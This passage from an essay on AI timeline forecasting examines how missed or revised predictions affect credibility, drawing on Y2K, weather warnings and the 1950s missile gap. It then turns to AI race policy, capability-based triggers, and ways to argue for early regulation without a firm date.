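Later evidence has also weakened his example. About five months after the essay appeared, OpenAI's o3 matched the experts on the virology test described earlier. The people who had warned about pathogens now look a year or two early rather than wrong about what models could do. That doesn't prove them right about the harm, but officials who had dismissed the warning in 2024 had less reason to prepare for the capabilities models had in 2025.

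Leicht accepts that his argument depends on whether smaller accidents come before severe danger. If they do, campaigners can save their credibility until those accidents happen. If AI systems instead become severely dangerous in a sudden jump, campaigners who waited may never get a chance to use the credibility they saved.

### Being early, and preventing the disaster

When a predicted date passes without the capability arriving, the forecast often implies a higher chance for the following year than it first gave, though people who heard the date as firm will relax. The invented forecaster in the first section gave a capability a 26% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and a 10% chance of arriving in 2029. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, which had a 74% chance of happening, the chance for 2029 rises to 10 ÷ 74, or 13.5%. The miss is a reason to trust this forecaster a little less,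 but not to think 2029 is safer than the forecast originally suggested.

A forecaster whose date has passed can always claim to have been right but early. Rode and Fischbeck describe Prince Charles warning of irretrievable ecosystem collapse and then, when the date passed, repeating the warning with a new one. Listeners can only tell whether a forecaster was early or wrong if the forecast gave a full range of dates at the start. Someone who said 51% by the end of 2031 has said in advance how surprising each year without the event should be. If they had named only 2028, all they could offer in 2029 would be a new date.

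A second reply is that a successful warning can look exactly like a false one. Before 2000, many computers stored years as two digits, so engineers expected systems to fail when "99" became "00". Little went wrong when the date changed. An article from Columbia Business School argues that the threat was real and attributes the outcome to repairs, on which governments and companies had spent some $300 billion to $500 billion.

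In the Bayesian example, how much trust the expert loses depends on whether the listener knows about the repairs. Suppose an expert gives a 90% chance of disaster if nobody acts, and the repairs remove nine-tenths of that risk. If the expert is well informed, the chance of disaster is now only 9%. When no disaster happens, a listener who knows about the repairs lowers their trust from 50% to 49%, while one who doesn't lowers it to 10%, as they would after any other near-certain prediction failed.

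The lack of serious computer failures at the Y2K rollover doesn't prove that all the money spent on repairs was well spent. Comparing countries that repaired a lot with countries that repaired little would help test this, though imperfectly, because even a country that did nothing benefited when software makers fixed the products it used. Without such a comparison, the claim that repairs prevented a disaster is as hard to refute as the claim that a missed forecast was right but early.

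The people who warned about the year 2000 problem also had unusual advantages. They knew the date and didn't have to forecast it, and engineers could find the faulty code and show that they had fixed it. Prevention in AI will often be harder to see. For example, maintainers in 2026 repaired flaws that Anthropic's Mythos had found, so those flaws can't now cause the attacks that would have shown how serious they were.

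### AI dates that move both ways

Most of the failed climate predictions gave a single date, so people could check them when it arrived. AI forecasters keep revising their dates before they come due, as Kokotajlo did in both directions within a year.

Weather forecasters have long feared that changing a forecast destroys trust. *The Effect of Forecast Inconsistency and Explicit Uncertainty Estimates on Trust* (Burgeno, 2022) tested this in four experiments. Participants played a school official who saw forecasts on Monday and Tuesday of how much snow would fall on Wednesday. They decided whether to close the schools, learned how much snow had fallen and rated their trust in the forecasts. In all four experiments, participants lost less trust when the forecast changed than when it was wrong. A changed forecast also made them more cautious, because they took the change as a sign of uncertainty.

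Burgeno describes how forecasters in October 2016 predicted extraordinary winds in western Washington state for a Saturday. Within days their model gave a much lower chance, but they left the public forecast unchanged for the sake of consistency. The extraordinary winds never came, and critics across the country attacked the forecast.

This is an argument for AI forecasters to publish each revision promptly, whichever direction it goes. The comparison is limited, though, because a snow forecast changes once and the outcome follows the next day, so people can see that the update helped. An AI forecast may change six times over several years before anyone knows which version was closest, and until then critics can present each change as a retraction.

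The largest recent errors about AI capabilities have mostly been underestimates. In weather forecasting, underestimates also damage trust in warnings. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) reports a regional survey in which people who thought their warning system made more errors, including missing tornadoes, trusted the weather service less. People with less trust were less likely to say they would act on a future warning.

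The weather service takes the blame for both kinds of error because it decides both when to issue a warning and when not to. In AI, different people do these jobs. Campaigners and groups like Kokotajlo's give the early dates, while expert panels tend to give the late ones. When a capability arrives sooner than the panel expected, the campaigners look far-sighted, even if their own dates were also too late, and few people outside the field go back to check what the panel said. When a capability arrives later than the campaigners predicted, journalists write about a failed prophecy.

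So forecasters lose credibility mainly when their dates are too early, and a cautious official body can protect itself by choosing later dates. Those who rely on these dates then lose time to prepare, as any health ministry relying on the virology study's dates would have.

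## When urgency produces racing or hasty rules

A forecast that a dangerous AI capability will arrive soon can lead governments to opposite policies. People who fear the technology take the forecast as a reason to slow down, while those who fear that a rival will get it first take it as a reason to speed up, as Vice President Vance did after reading *AI 2027*.

Suppose a dangerous capability has a probability p of arriving during a government's term. If it arrives, having slowed down avoids harm A from accidents and misuse but causes harm B because a rival is ahead. The expected gain from slowing down is p(A − B). A forecast that raises p makes the decision more important, but it can't change whether A is larger than B.

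A near forecast date changes which measures look practical. A country can speed up on its own, but a joint slowdown requires negotiating with its rival. A government that believes dangerous capabilities are two years away may therefore race simply because it sees no time for anything else.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) recounts that the Soviet Union successfully tested one in August 1957 and weeks later used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite.

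That November, President Eisenhower received a commissioned forecast from the Security Resources Panel (1957), now known as the Gaither report. It warned of a threat "which may become critical in 1959 or early 1960", when Soviet missiles might be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. The panel recommended increasing the planned initial force of American ICBMs from 80 to 600. Its highest-ranked measures would cost $19 billion over five years, and those to protect civilians another $25 billion. The defence budget was then $38 billion a year.

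A month later, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). They lowered the figure in 1960 (*Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, Office of the Historian) and cut it drastically in 1961 (*Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, Office of the Historian). The table shows how many missiles they expected the Soviet Union to have ready to launch.

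| Estimate | 1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 possible | – |
| February 1960, main estimate | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| September 1961, main estimate | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| September 1961, Air Force | About 50 | About 250 |
| Actual number | 4 | – |

Even the low end of the 1960 estimate was 35 times the actual figure, for a date less than a year and a half away. The actual figure comes from historians at a JFK Library panel discussion, *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*.

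The analysts had good evidence about Soviet missile tests but almost none about production or deployment. In a 1961 briefing note, one of them wrote that they would have preferred to give no numbers but felt the threat was too important for that. So they reasoned from what Soviet factories could build and how useful the missiles would be, and decided that a lack of evidence for missile bases did not mean there were none. But Soviet leaders had apparently decided around 1958 to build only a few of their cumbersome first ICBMs and wait for a better model. British analysts made more accurate estimates of the ICBM programme from much the same raw intelligence, so the assumptions were at fault as well as the data.

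Critics also made a mismatched comparison, between the number of missiles the Soviet Union could build and the number the United States planned to build. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* explains that until January 1960 the Defense Department told Congress how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, not how many it probably would.

The historian John Prados told an audience at the JFK Library how the claim of a three-to-one Soviet lead reached the public in 1960. Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, refused to tell a Senate committee what the latest estimate contained, so Senator Stuart Symington asked him to divide 36 by 12. The next day's New York Times reported that Dulles had conceded the three-to-one lead. Eisenhower doubted the gap, but he couldn't explain why without revealing the spy planes that were photographing Soviet territory.

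John F. Kennedy made the gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. According to Day's *Of myths and missiles*, Dulles had briefed him on Soviet missiles that July, so he had some knowledge of the intelligence. But the official estimate was still 140 to 200, so a candidate who said the Soviet Union would be ahead was repeating a bad forecast rather than inventing one.

The first successful spy satellite mission came in August 1960, and a year later the agencies had enough photographs to rule out many suspected missile sites. The United States had never deployed fewer ICBMs than the Soviet Union.

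### What the forecast led to

Kennedy expanded the missile programme just as the forecast of a missile gap was proving wrong. In his *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget* (1961), sent in March, he asked for 29 Polaris missile submarines instead of the planned 19, and for shipyards to deliver 12 a year instead of 5. He also wanted to double the production capacity for Minuteman, a new ICBM, and called the spare capacity insurance that "may never need to be used". According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, senior officials knew by about then that there was no gap, though the formal estimates did not reflect this until September.

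By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers and 41 Polaris submarines with 656 more, according to McNamara's *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967).

Historians disagree about how much of this the forecasts caused. The CIA's internal review, written in 1968, concluded that the estimates had "contributed to" the crisis but did not cause it, and blamed the shock of Sputnik and public comparisons of the two countries' forces. The agency was judging its own work, though it admitted that it had "grossly overestimated" the Soviet force. A later CIA publication, *What was the Missile Gap?*, calls the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous". The Arms Control Association puts more weight on who benefited from high estimates: the Air Force, which could use them to justify more American missiles, and the Democrats, who gained votes from them.

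Bargaining seems to have mattered as much as any estimate in setting the size of the Minuteman force. Kaplan says the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted 2,000 missiles, the Air Force's strategic command wanted 10,000 and the White House wanted 600. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara chose 1,000 and told Kennedy it was the lowest number the chiefs would accept. The historian Tim Naftali adds that officials feared a new Soviet programme might put America behind four years later. Prados thinks the government did cut back Minuteman because it discovered there was no gap. If so, the correction reduced the force, but not to the 600 missiles the White House had wanted.

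The missile gap can't explain the whole build-up, because 19 of the 29 submarines in Kennedy's plan were already in the programme he inherited. The ten he added carried 16 missiles each, or 160 in total.

Kaplan says the missiles that the United States built in response to the false forecast may have provoked the Soviet Union to build its own, but that others think it would have built the same force anyway. Naftali sees a different danger, in correcting the forecast publicly. Soviet records suggest that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his strength because he feared an American attack. When an American official publicly announced that the United States was ahead, Khrushchev could no longer rely on his bluff for protection and became more aggressive, which Naftali believes led to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

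### Calls to race for artificial general intelligence

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay urging the United States to stay ahead in AI. He extrapolated from past growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, and called artificial general intelligence by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He expected superintelligence to follow soon, once AI systems took over AI research. He also expected the American government to be running a national AI project by about 2027 or 2028.

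Aschenbrenner thought a Chinese lead would threaten the survival of free countries. He also took the technical dangers seriously and wanted AI companies to guard their models much more closely. He thought a comfortable lead would make the world safer because the leading country could use part of it to slow down and solve safety problems. *AI 2027* has the same year in its title and gives a similar account of automated research, but its authors later recommended an agreement with China to avoid a race. The two works differ on what a lead is worth and whether anyone would give it up, and a timeline forecast can't settle either question.

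Five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. This proposal was the first of 32 recommendations in the commission's annual report, according to MeriTalk.

The recommendation gives no date. Commissioner Michael Kuiken defended it in Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), saying this was where everyone was heading and the United States had to be "the first mover". Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, the report also described the United States and China as "neck and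 neck", with the lead depending on the technology.

The commission publicly based its call for a race on rivalry, which shows that a government body can make such a call without a timeline forecast. Its members may have read Aschenbrenner, who had also compared a national AI project to the Manhattan Project, but the shared comparison is weak evidence that he influenced them.

Anthropic has used the same near-term forecast to argue for both restraint and speed. In recommendations to the White House in March 2025, it said it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. It asked for government testing of AI models and tighter chip export controls, and also for 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027.

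The argument for export controls depends partly on when powerful AI is expected. Denying China advanced chips helps most before China can make comparable ones, so the controls look best to someone who expects powerful AI within a few years. Someone who expects it in 2050 could reasonably worry that, for most of that time, the controls will encourage China to build its own chip industry. The case for new power plants also depends on the date, but it is more awkward for anyone worried about safety, because more power could make powerful AI arrive sooner.

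### Settling for what passes quickly

Short timelines can also push advocates towards whatever they can get passed in a few months. In 1957 the Gaither panel thought the laws governing the Defense Department's organisation were out of date and might soon become "intolerable", but feared that a radical reorganisation would cause confusion and temporarily weaken the country's defences. It therefore put immediate steps first, including some that needed no new law, and suggested more limited legal changes to follow. That was sensible if the danger was going to peak in 1959. There turned out to be time for slower work, and the satellites that settled the argument themselves took several years to develop.

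A simple calculation can show the harm in treating a date as firm. The invented forecaster from the first section gives a capability a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 44% chance by the end of 2030. Suppose campaigners have the resources for only one of two proposals at the start of 2027. A voluntary scheme would take a year to set up and remove 10% of the danger. A properly staffed regulator would take four years and remove 50%.

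| | Chance of being ready in time | Danger removed if ready | Expected reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary scheme | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Regulator | 56% | 50% | 28% |

The regulator is about three times as valuable as the voluntary scheme. (The table counts the forecaster's "later or never" as later. If half of that share is "never", the regulator is still more than twice as valuable.) But campaigners who take 2028, the most likely year, as a firm date will think the regulator is certain to come too late and will choose the voluntary scheme. With these numbers, that is the better choice only if the regulator's chance of being ready in time is below 18%. Some forecasters have timelines short enough to put the chance that low, and for them the voluntary scheme is the right one.

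A government that never builds the slower institution also has to improvise when something alarming happens. In June 2026, for example, American officials improvised by using export controls on two Anthropic models.

Leicht goes further, recommending that each AI policy organisation bet on one specific course of events and choose its staff, allies and proposals to suit. He accepts that a wrong bet could leave an organisation nearly obsolete, but expects the movement to survive because different groups will bet differently. But if the groups all read the same few forecasters and depend on the same funders, many of them may bet on the same early year, and nobody will have worked on institutions for the 2030s.

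### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Forecasts about AI can change how soon powerful systems arrive. Investors who read that such systems are close may pay for more data centres, which speeds up their arrival. Governments that read the same forecast may pass rules that delay them. Leicht thinks the suspicion that prominent AI predictions become self-fulfilling is well justified, though he doesn't measure the effect.

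A forecaster who knows how readers will respond can allow for it. Suppose a capability would have a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 if nobody published a forecast. If investors respond to a published probability q by raising the true chance by a fifth of q, the forecaster needs a number that is still correct after publication:

q = 30% + 0.2q, so q = 37.5%

If governments respond instead, and their rules lower the chance by a fifth of q:

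q = 30% − 0.2q, so q = 25%

The technology is the same in both cases. Nobody knows how large the response will be, or even whether investors or governments will respond more strongly, and this uncertainty adds an error to the forecast that no benchmark can reduce.

Passing a law in response to a forecast also makes the forecast hard to score. Suppose one forecaster gives a capability a 60% chance of arriving by a certain date and another gives it 20%. Legislators believe the first and pass a law that delays the capability past that date. The first forecaster then gets a Brier score of 0.36 and the second gets 0.04, where lower is better, although the first may have been right about what would have happened without the law.

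Forecasters can avoid this by stating a condition, as the AI Futures Project does by assuming no government slowdown. But nobody can score a forecast if its condition fails, so a record of conditional forecasts leaves out the warnings that worked.

Any forecaster whose prediction fails can claim that the response to it prevented the outcome, so the timing is worth checking. For the missile gap, the timing rules this out. The Soviet Union apparently chose a small first force around 1958, about three years before Kennedy's expansion, so the estimates of 500 missiles were wrong for reasons other than the American build-up.

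### Whether there would have been a race anyway

One could object that this blames forecasts too much. The United States and the Soviet Union were already rivals, and Sputnik would have frightened Americans even without a panel's report. In AI, companies compete for customers, and Washington and Beijing each have military and economic reasons to want the best systems. The commission's recommendation supports this objection because it did not depend on a forecast date.

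The reply is strongest as a claim about published forecasts. A company that spends tens of billions of dollars on data centres must have some idea of when they will pay off, but it can base that on its own unreleased models. The question is whether public forecasts add anything to what the people in charge already believe.

The timing of decisions could help to answer it. If spending plans and export policy followed the AI Futures Project's forecast revisions in both directions, and changed before companies released new models, that would suggest the forecasts mattered. If plans changed only after model releases or moves by competitors, the reply would look right.

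Internal documents would be better evidence, especially drafts that show what officials or executives intended before they read a forecast and what they changed afterwards. Such papers can stay secret for decades, and historians still argue about the missile gap even though both sides' archives are partly open. In February 1963 Kennedy asked for a study of where the missile gap had come from, and in May a Defense Department official produced a memo of about 24 pages tracing how the estimates had changed. Naftali thinks Kennedy wanted to use it to argue for buying fewer Minuteman missiles.

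## Ways to argue for early action without a firm date

A law can be slow to take effect, and a dangerous capability could arrive before then even if its median forecast year is later. An advocate can therefore argue for starting early without naming a year.

### The cost of waiting a year

Suppose a law takes three years to pass and put into effect, and a forecaster gives the capability a lognormal wait with a median of four years and a spread of 0.8. The chance that it arrives within t years is:

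P(t) = Φ(ln(t ÷ median) ÷ spread)

If legislators start now, the chance that the capability comes first is Φ(ln(3 ÷ 4) ÷ 0.8) = Φ(−0.36), or 36%. If they start a year later, the chance rises to 50%.

Acting too soon also has a drawback, because legislators who wait a year may learn enough to write a better law. The law has a 64% chance of being in time if they start now and a 50% chance if they wait. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the later law would be more than 1.28 times as effective (64 ÷ 50). The table repeats the calculation for other medians.

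| Median wait | Capability first if work starts now | Capability first if work starts in a year | Improvement needed to justify waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 92% | 96% | About 100% |
| 4 years | 36% | 50% | 28% |
| 10 years | 7% | 13% | 7% |
| 20 years | 1% | 2% | 1% |

With a 20-year median, waiting a year adds little risk, and almost anything legislators learn in that time will justify the delay. With a one-year median, waiting adds only four percentage points of risk, but only because the law will almost certainly be late anyway. Someone who believes that median should look for something faster than a law that takes three years.

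Companies also have to comply with an early law for an extra year. If a law would prevent $10 billion of damage by being ready in time, starting now rather than a year from now is worth up to $1.4 billion in extra costs when the median forecast is four years away, but only about $130 million when it is 20 years away. These figures somewhat overstate the case for speed, because they leave out any damage a late law would prevent.

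The case for acting early depends on a forecast's spread as well as its median. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a median of 2038 for AI that is doubling the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. That is twelve years away, but his 80% range runs from 3 years to 100, which leaves a 10% chance of arrival within three years. A forecaster with the same median and a narrower spread of 0.8 would put that chance at 4%. Ord's greater uncertainty gives him more reason to start work now on a law that would take three years.

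Ord's argument still leaves room for slow projects. A book takes about five years to plan, publish and have an influence, and he gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving in that time. The book would therefore probably have its influence before transformative AI arrives, as would many other slow projects, such as founding a research field. He recommends that governments do more to prepare for early arrival, but suspects that people already working on AI safety may be betting on it too heavily.

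### Publishing a range with conditions and updates

A forecaster can publish several dates with their probabilities, state what the forecast assumes about government action, and say when the next update is due. The AI Futures Project now does much of this: it publishes several updates a year and states its assumption that no government slows development.

Presidential terms may be a more useful unit for politicians than years. By early 2026, Kokotajlo had published a forecast with a modal year of 2028, a median year of 2030 and an 80% range from 2027 to after 2050. Ord converted it into a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% after that. Ord thinks almost everyone who hears "4 years" takes it to mean between three and five.

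Advocates may worry that giving a range will make them sound uninformed. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, some participants read only a single figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Others also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

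Across the four experiments, the range reduced trust in the number slightly (d = −0.15) and had no detectable effect on trust in its source. The vague sentence reduced trust in the number much more (d = −0.55) and trust in the source slightly (d = −0.21). The word "estimated" didn't harm trust, but readers didn't notice that it expressed uncertainty, so an advocate who writes "an estimated arrival date of 2028" probably hasn't told them that the date is uncertain.

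The team then ran a test on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Readers who saw the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" after the main figure considered that figure less certain, but trusted it and the statisticians as much as other readers did.

These were present-day facts with narrow ranges, whereas an AI forecast concerns the future and may cover 25 years. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a closer comparison, an experiment with 2,309 British adults in May 2020. Some read that about 591 people a day would die of COVID-19 in the coming week, and some of those also saw a range of 371 to 1,081. The range did not reduce trust in the projection or in the people who made it. However, the paper cites another study in which a range around future COVID-19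 deaths did lower trust in scientists generally.

Most of the evidence suggests that communicating uncertainty has little effect on trust on average. In *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall change in trust in the source. Only seven of the studies were free of major flaws in their method, and most used invented settings. An average near zero may also hide differences between readers. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) expected people to trust uncertain evidence less when it supported what they already believed. If that is right, giving a range could reduce trust most among a campaign's own supporters.

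Disagreement among experts is harder to present than a range. *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication* found that reporting such disagreement never had positive effects in the studies it covered, while quantified ranges had positive effects or none. AI forecasters disagree by decades. An advocate could combine their forecasts into one wide range, as Ord suggests for three well-known forecasters, but should still say that the experts disagree.

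AI forecasts also usually have no upper bound on when a capability will arrive. SciCommBites' *Striking the Right Degree of Uncertainty for Communicating Global Warming Impacts* summarises an experiment on sea-level rise in which people trusted scientists most when a prediction had both a lower and an upper bound. Trust fell if the message added that some uncertainty could never be removed. An honest AI forecaster has to say something like that, because the capability may never arrive.

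A range helps later, if the forecast turns out to be wrong. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, asked 328 British adults to imagine an official announcing a new vaccine. In one version, the official said the vaccine was 60% effective and would allow restrictions to end. In the other, the official said it was 50% to 70% effective, explained why the figure was imprecise, and expressed only a hope that restrictions could end. Participants trusted both officials equally at first. After learning that the vaccine was nearer to 40% effective, they lost more trust in the confident official (d = 0.34).

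The cautious official was also wrong, because 40% is outside the range of 50% to 70%. Participants may have forgiven the mistake because of the explanation and the milder promises rather than the range, since the experiment changed all three together. AI forecasters therefore have a reason to explain why their ranges are wide, as well as publishing them.

A range of dates also makes it easier for a minister to do nothing. Ord expects many ministers to hear a wide range and choose whichever date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

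### Rules that wait for a measurement

A capability trigger is a rule that takes effect when a model reaches a measured capability, whatever the date. An if-then commitment applies this to a company's own conduct. If tests show that a model can do a specified dangerous thing, the company must have specified safeguards in place before it goes further. Anthropic's safety policy works this way, and the White House order of June 2026 selects models for early government review by how well they can hack.

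Trigger-based rules, which take effect only once a capability exists, appeal to people who disagree about when that will happen. Someone who expects the capability in 2050 can accept a strict rule because they don't expect it to restrict anyone for decades.

But preparing safeguards takes time, so the trigger has to come before the danger. How far before depends on how fast the capability is growing:

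trigger level = dangerous level × 2^(−preparation time ÷ doubling time)

Suppose officials consider an 80% time horizon of 40 hours dangerous for some kind of work, and safeguards take a year to prepare. The trigger for starting preparation must be set at 5 hours if horizons double every four months, but can be set at 12 hours if they double every seven. Officials who chose 12 hours and then faced the faster growth would have about seven months to prepare instead of a year.

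Someone therefore has to forecast the growth rate before writing the rule. A trigger also can't replace early legislation, because the law has to be in place by the time models reach the trigger. If legislators waited until then to start work on a law that takes three years, and horizons doubled every four months, they would have to set the trigger at under five minutes, a level the best models passed well before 2026.

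Measurement error causes more trouble. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours on the easier 50% standard. If officials had set a 12-hour trigger on that standard, nobody could have said with confidence whether the model had crossed it.

Forecasters can also help choose which test should trigger action. In the pilot survey described earlier, METR asked experts and superforecasters which results would change their forecasts of a threefold acceleration in AI progress. The two groups' estimates would move close together if AI beat human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. A win on the day-long problems of RE-Bench would change neither group's forecasts much, because many already expected it by 2027. The month-long projects would therefore make a better trigger, if anyone can run such a test quickly enough.

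Agreeing on the test would not settle what to do next. The typical expert put the chance of each of several extreme events, such as energy use halving or doubling in a year, above 18%, while the typical superforecaster put it below 0.5%. The gap remained even when METR told both groups to assume that progress had sped up tenfold.

### Forecasts built into the triggers

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, meaning AI development that speeds up because AI does more of the research. The threshold is met if the company observes the speed-up or expects it. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It wrote that the decision was "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

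METR had published its own estimate five days earlier, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal company data, METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

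METR, the outside evaluator, reported that a speed-up had already begun, while Anthropic justified its decision by what it expected to happen. Both can be right, since faster improvement on well-specified tasks doesn't prove that AI research as a whole has accelerated enough to cross the threshold. Outsiders can't easily judge, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

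Including expected progress in the threshold makes sense, because a company that waited to observe the acceleration might have too little time to respond. But it also makes the trigger depend on a forecast, which triggers were supposed to avoid. A company can delay its own obligations by forecasting slower progress, and critics can dismiss an early declaration as speculation. Publishing the forecast behind the decision, with probabilities, would at least let others check it later.

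The European Union asks developers for forecasts of this kind in its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, or they can show it by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission's powers to enforce the underlying rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. METR (2025) wrote an example safety policy, based mainly on the code's safety chapter, that includes a section for "Estimated timelines to higher tiers", where a tier is a level of risk that a model might reach.

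The Commission has since met with the code's signatories to discuss how developers should make these estimates, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*. A central proposal was that developers use structured forecasting methods to estimate when a future model might exceed the highest risk tier that any of their existing models had reached. The Commission is also considering combining forecasts from across the industry.

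Developers are well placed to make such forecasts because they know what they are training. They also have a reason to predict later dates, which may postpone the scrutiny that a near date invites. Combining the forecasts would reduce the effect of one company's bias, but not of a bias that all of them share. A regulator could discourage both kinds of bias by scoring each company's past estimates, though a company also influences the outcome it is scored on when it decides which tier its own model has reached.

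### Measures that help on any timeline

Some measures are useful whether a capability arrives in two years or twenty. In March 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark listed several "no regret" actions he had supported for this reason, including independent testing of AI models, better monitoring of the economy and stronger security at AI companies (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 405*). He also included more chip factories and power stations, though these could bring powerful AI sooner.

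*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) has the most developed list of proposals. It distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a rule requiring nutrition labels concerns process. All fifteen of the paper's proposals concern process. They include government registration of the most advanced models, outside risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, whistleblower protections and a written account of how a company would shut a system down.

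Governments still had much to do when the paper appeared in February 2025. By its count, the EU had adopted nine of the fifteen measures fully and five partly. Britain and the United States each had only one, a government institute for AI safety. California and New York have since passed laws covering some of the others.

Written records can change behaviour even if no regulator reads them. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because an opponent could use the document in court. Casper and colleagues argue that requiring companies to keep these records removes this incentive to stay silent. The requirement would also let courts compare a company's records with its competitors' records, so a careless company would have to explain why others had done more.

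Such rules still burden developers. The paper calls the downside of registration "practically negligible", which is fair for a large company filling in a form. It is less fair for mandatory outside testing, which critics fear start-ups will struggle to afford. The paper responds that the biggest developers have already promised to do the most burdensome things on the list.

A more serious weakness is that reporting doesn't stop anyone from doing anything dangerous. Clark said his own "no regret" actions would almost certainly not be enough if powerful AI arrived in late 2026 or 2027. He was reluctant to go further because bolder policies might depend on short timelines, and dramatic warnings that failed to come true could make policymakers ignore later ones.

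The case for building government capacity to test AI models doesn't depend on a firm date, because that capacity takes years to build and has many uses. A government with staff who can test models can enforce a rule that takes effect at a set capability level, check a company's forecast or investigate an incident. If the dangerous capability arrives later than expected, the government will have paid some salaries earlier than it needed to.

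### Forecasting what a policy would change

Most timeline forecasts cover when something may happen but not what the government could do about it. Forecasters can instead estimate the risk twice, with and without a proposed policy. The biology experts described earlier did this, estimating that safeguards would cut the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic from 1.25% to 0.4% in one scenario.

A comparison can be useful even if both numbers are badly wrong. If the experts overstated each risk tenfold, the true figures would be 0.125% without the safeguards and 0.04% with them, and the safeguards would still remove about two-thirds of the risk. But the absolute benefit would be a tenth as large, so an expensive policy might no longer be worthwhile.

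Nobody can score the whole comparison, because the government either adopts the policy or doesn't. A partial remedy is to also ask forecasters about early, observable effects, such as how many DNA suppliers will screen orders a year after a law passes. Accurate answers would not prove that the forecasters understood epidemics, but badly wrong ones would be a reason to distrust the larger estimate.

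It can also be hard to say what would happen without the policy. A reader commenting on an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that companies make their systems more reliable and easier to control anyway, because customers want products that follow instructions. A forecast of AI risk "without safety measures" therefore describes something that would not happen. Forecasters can avoid this problem by comparing the risk under a particular law with the risk under the rules already in force.

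### How much evidence to demand

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues against using probability estimates at all when the danger is human extinction. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from similar drivers' accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids using physics and thousands of smaller impacts. There are no comparable past events or reliable theory for extinction caused by AI, so forecasters have to rely on their own judgement. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it near zero, even after months of trying to persuade each other.

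A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't solve this, because people who exaggerate tiny risks can still have excellent records. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never gives less than 1%. The first is better, but it would take about a trillion forecasts to show this reliably with the Brier score.

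Their conclusion is partly about political legitimacy. They think a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people an explanation, and that a guess doesn't count as one. They oppose restrictions on AI development but support policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

They also accept forecasts of milestones such as test scores and economic effects, so their argument doesn't rule out most of the timeline forecasts that campaigners use. They object, though, that the definitions in these forecasts are often too weak. They agreed with a 96% forecast on Metaculus that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but only because the question defined this by exam results, which they thought gave policymakers very little information.

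Defenders of forecasting reply that numerical forecasts, unlike vague warnings, can be checked. *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at Metaculus, argues that probabilities show over time who predicts AI progress well, and that they complement scenarios rather than replace them. This is a good defence of milestone forecasts, but it doesn't answer the point about extinction, where no record of past accuracy can exist.

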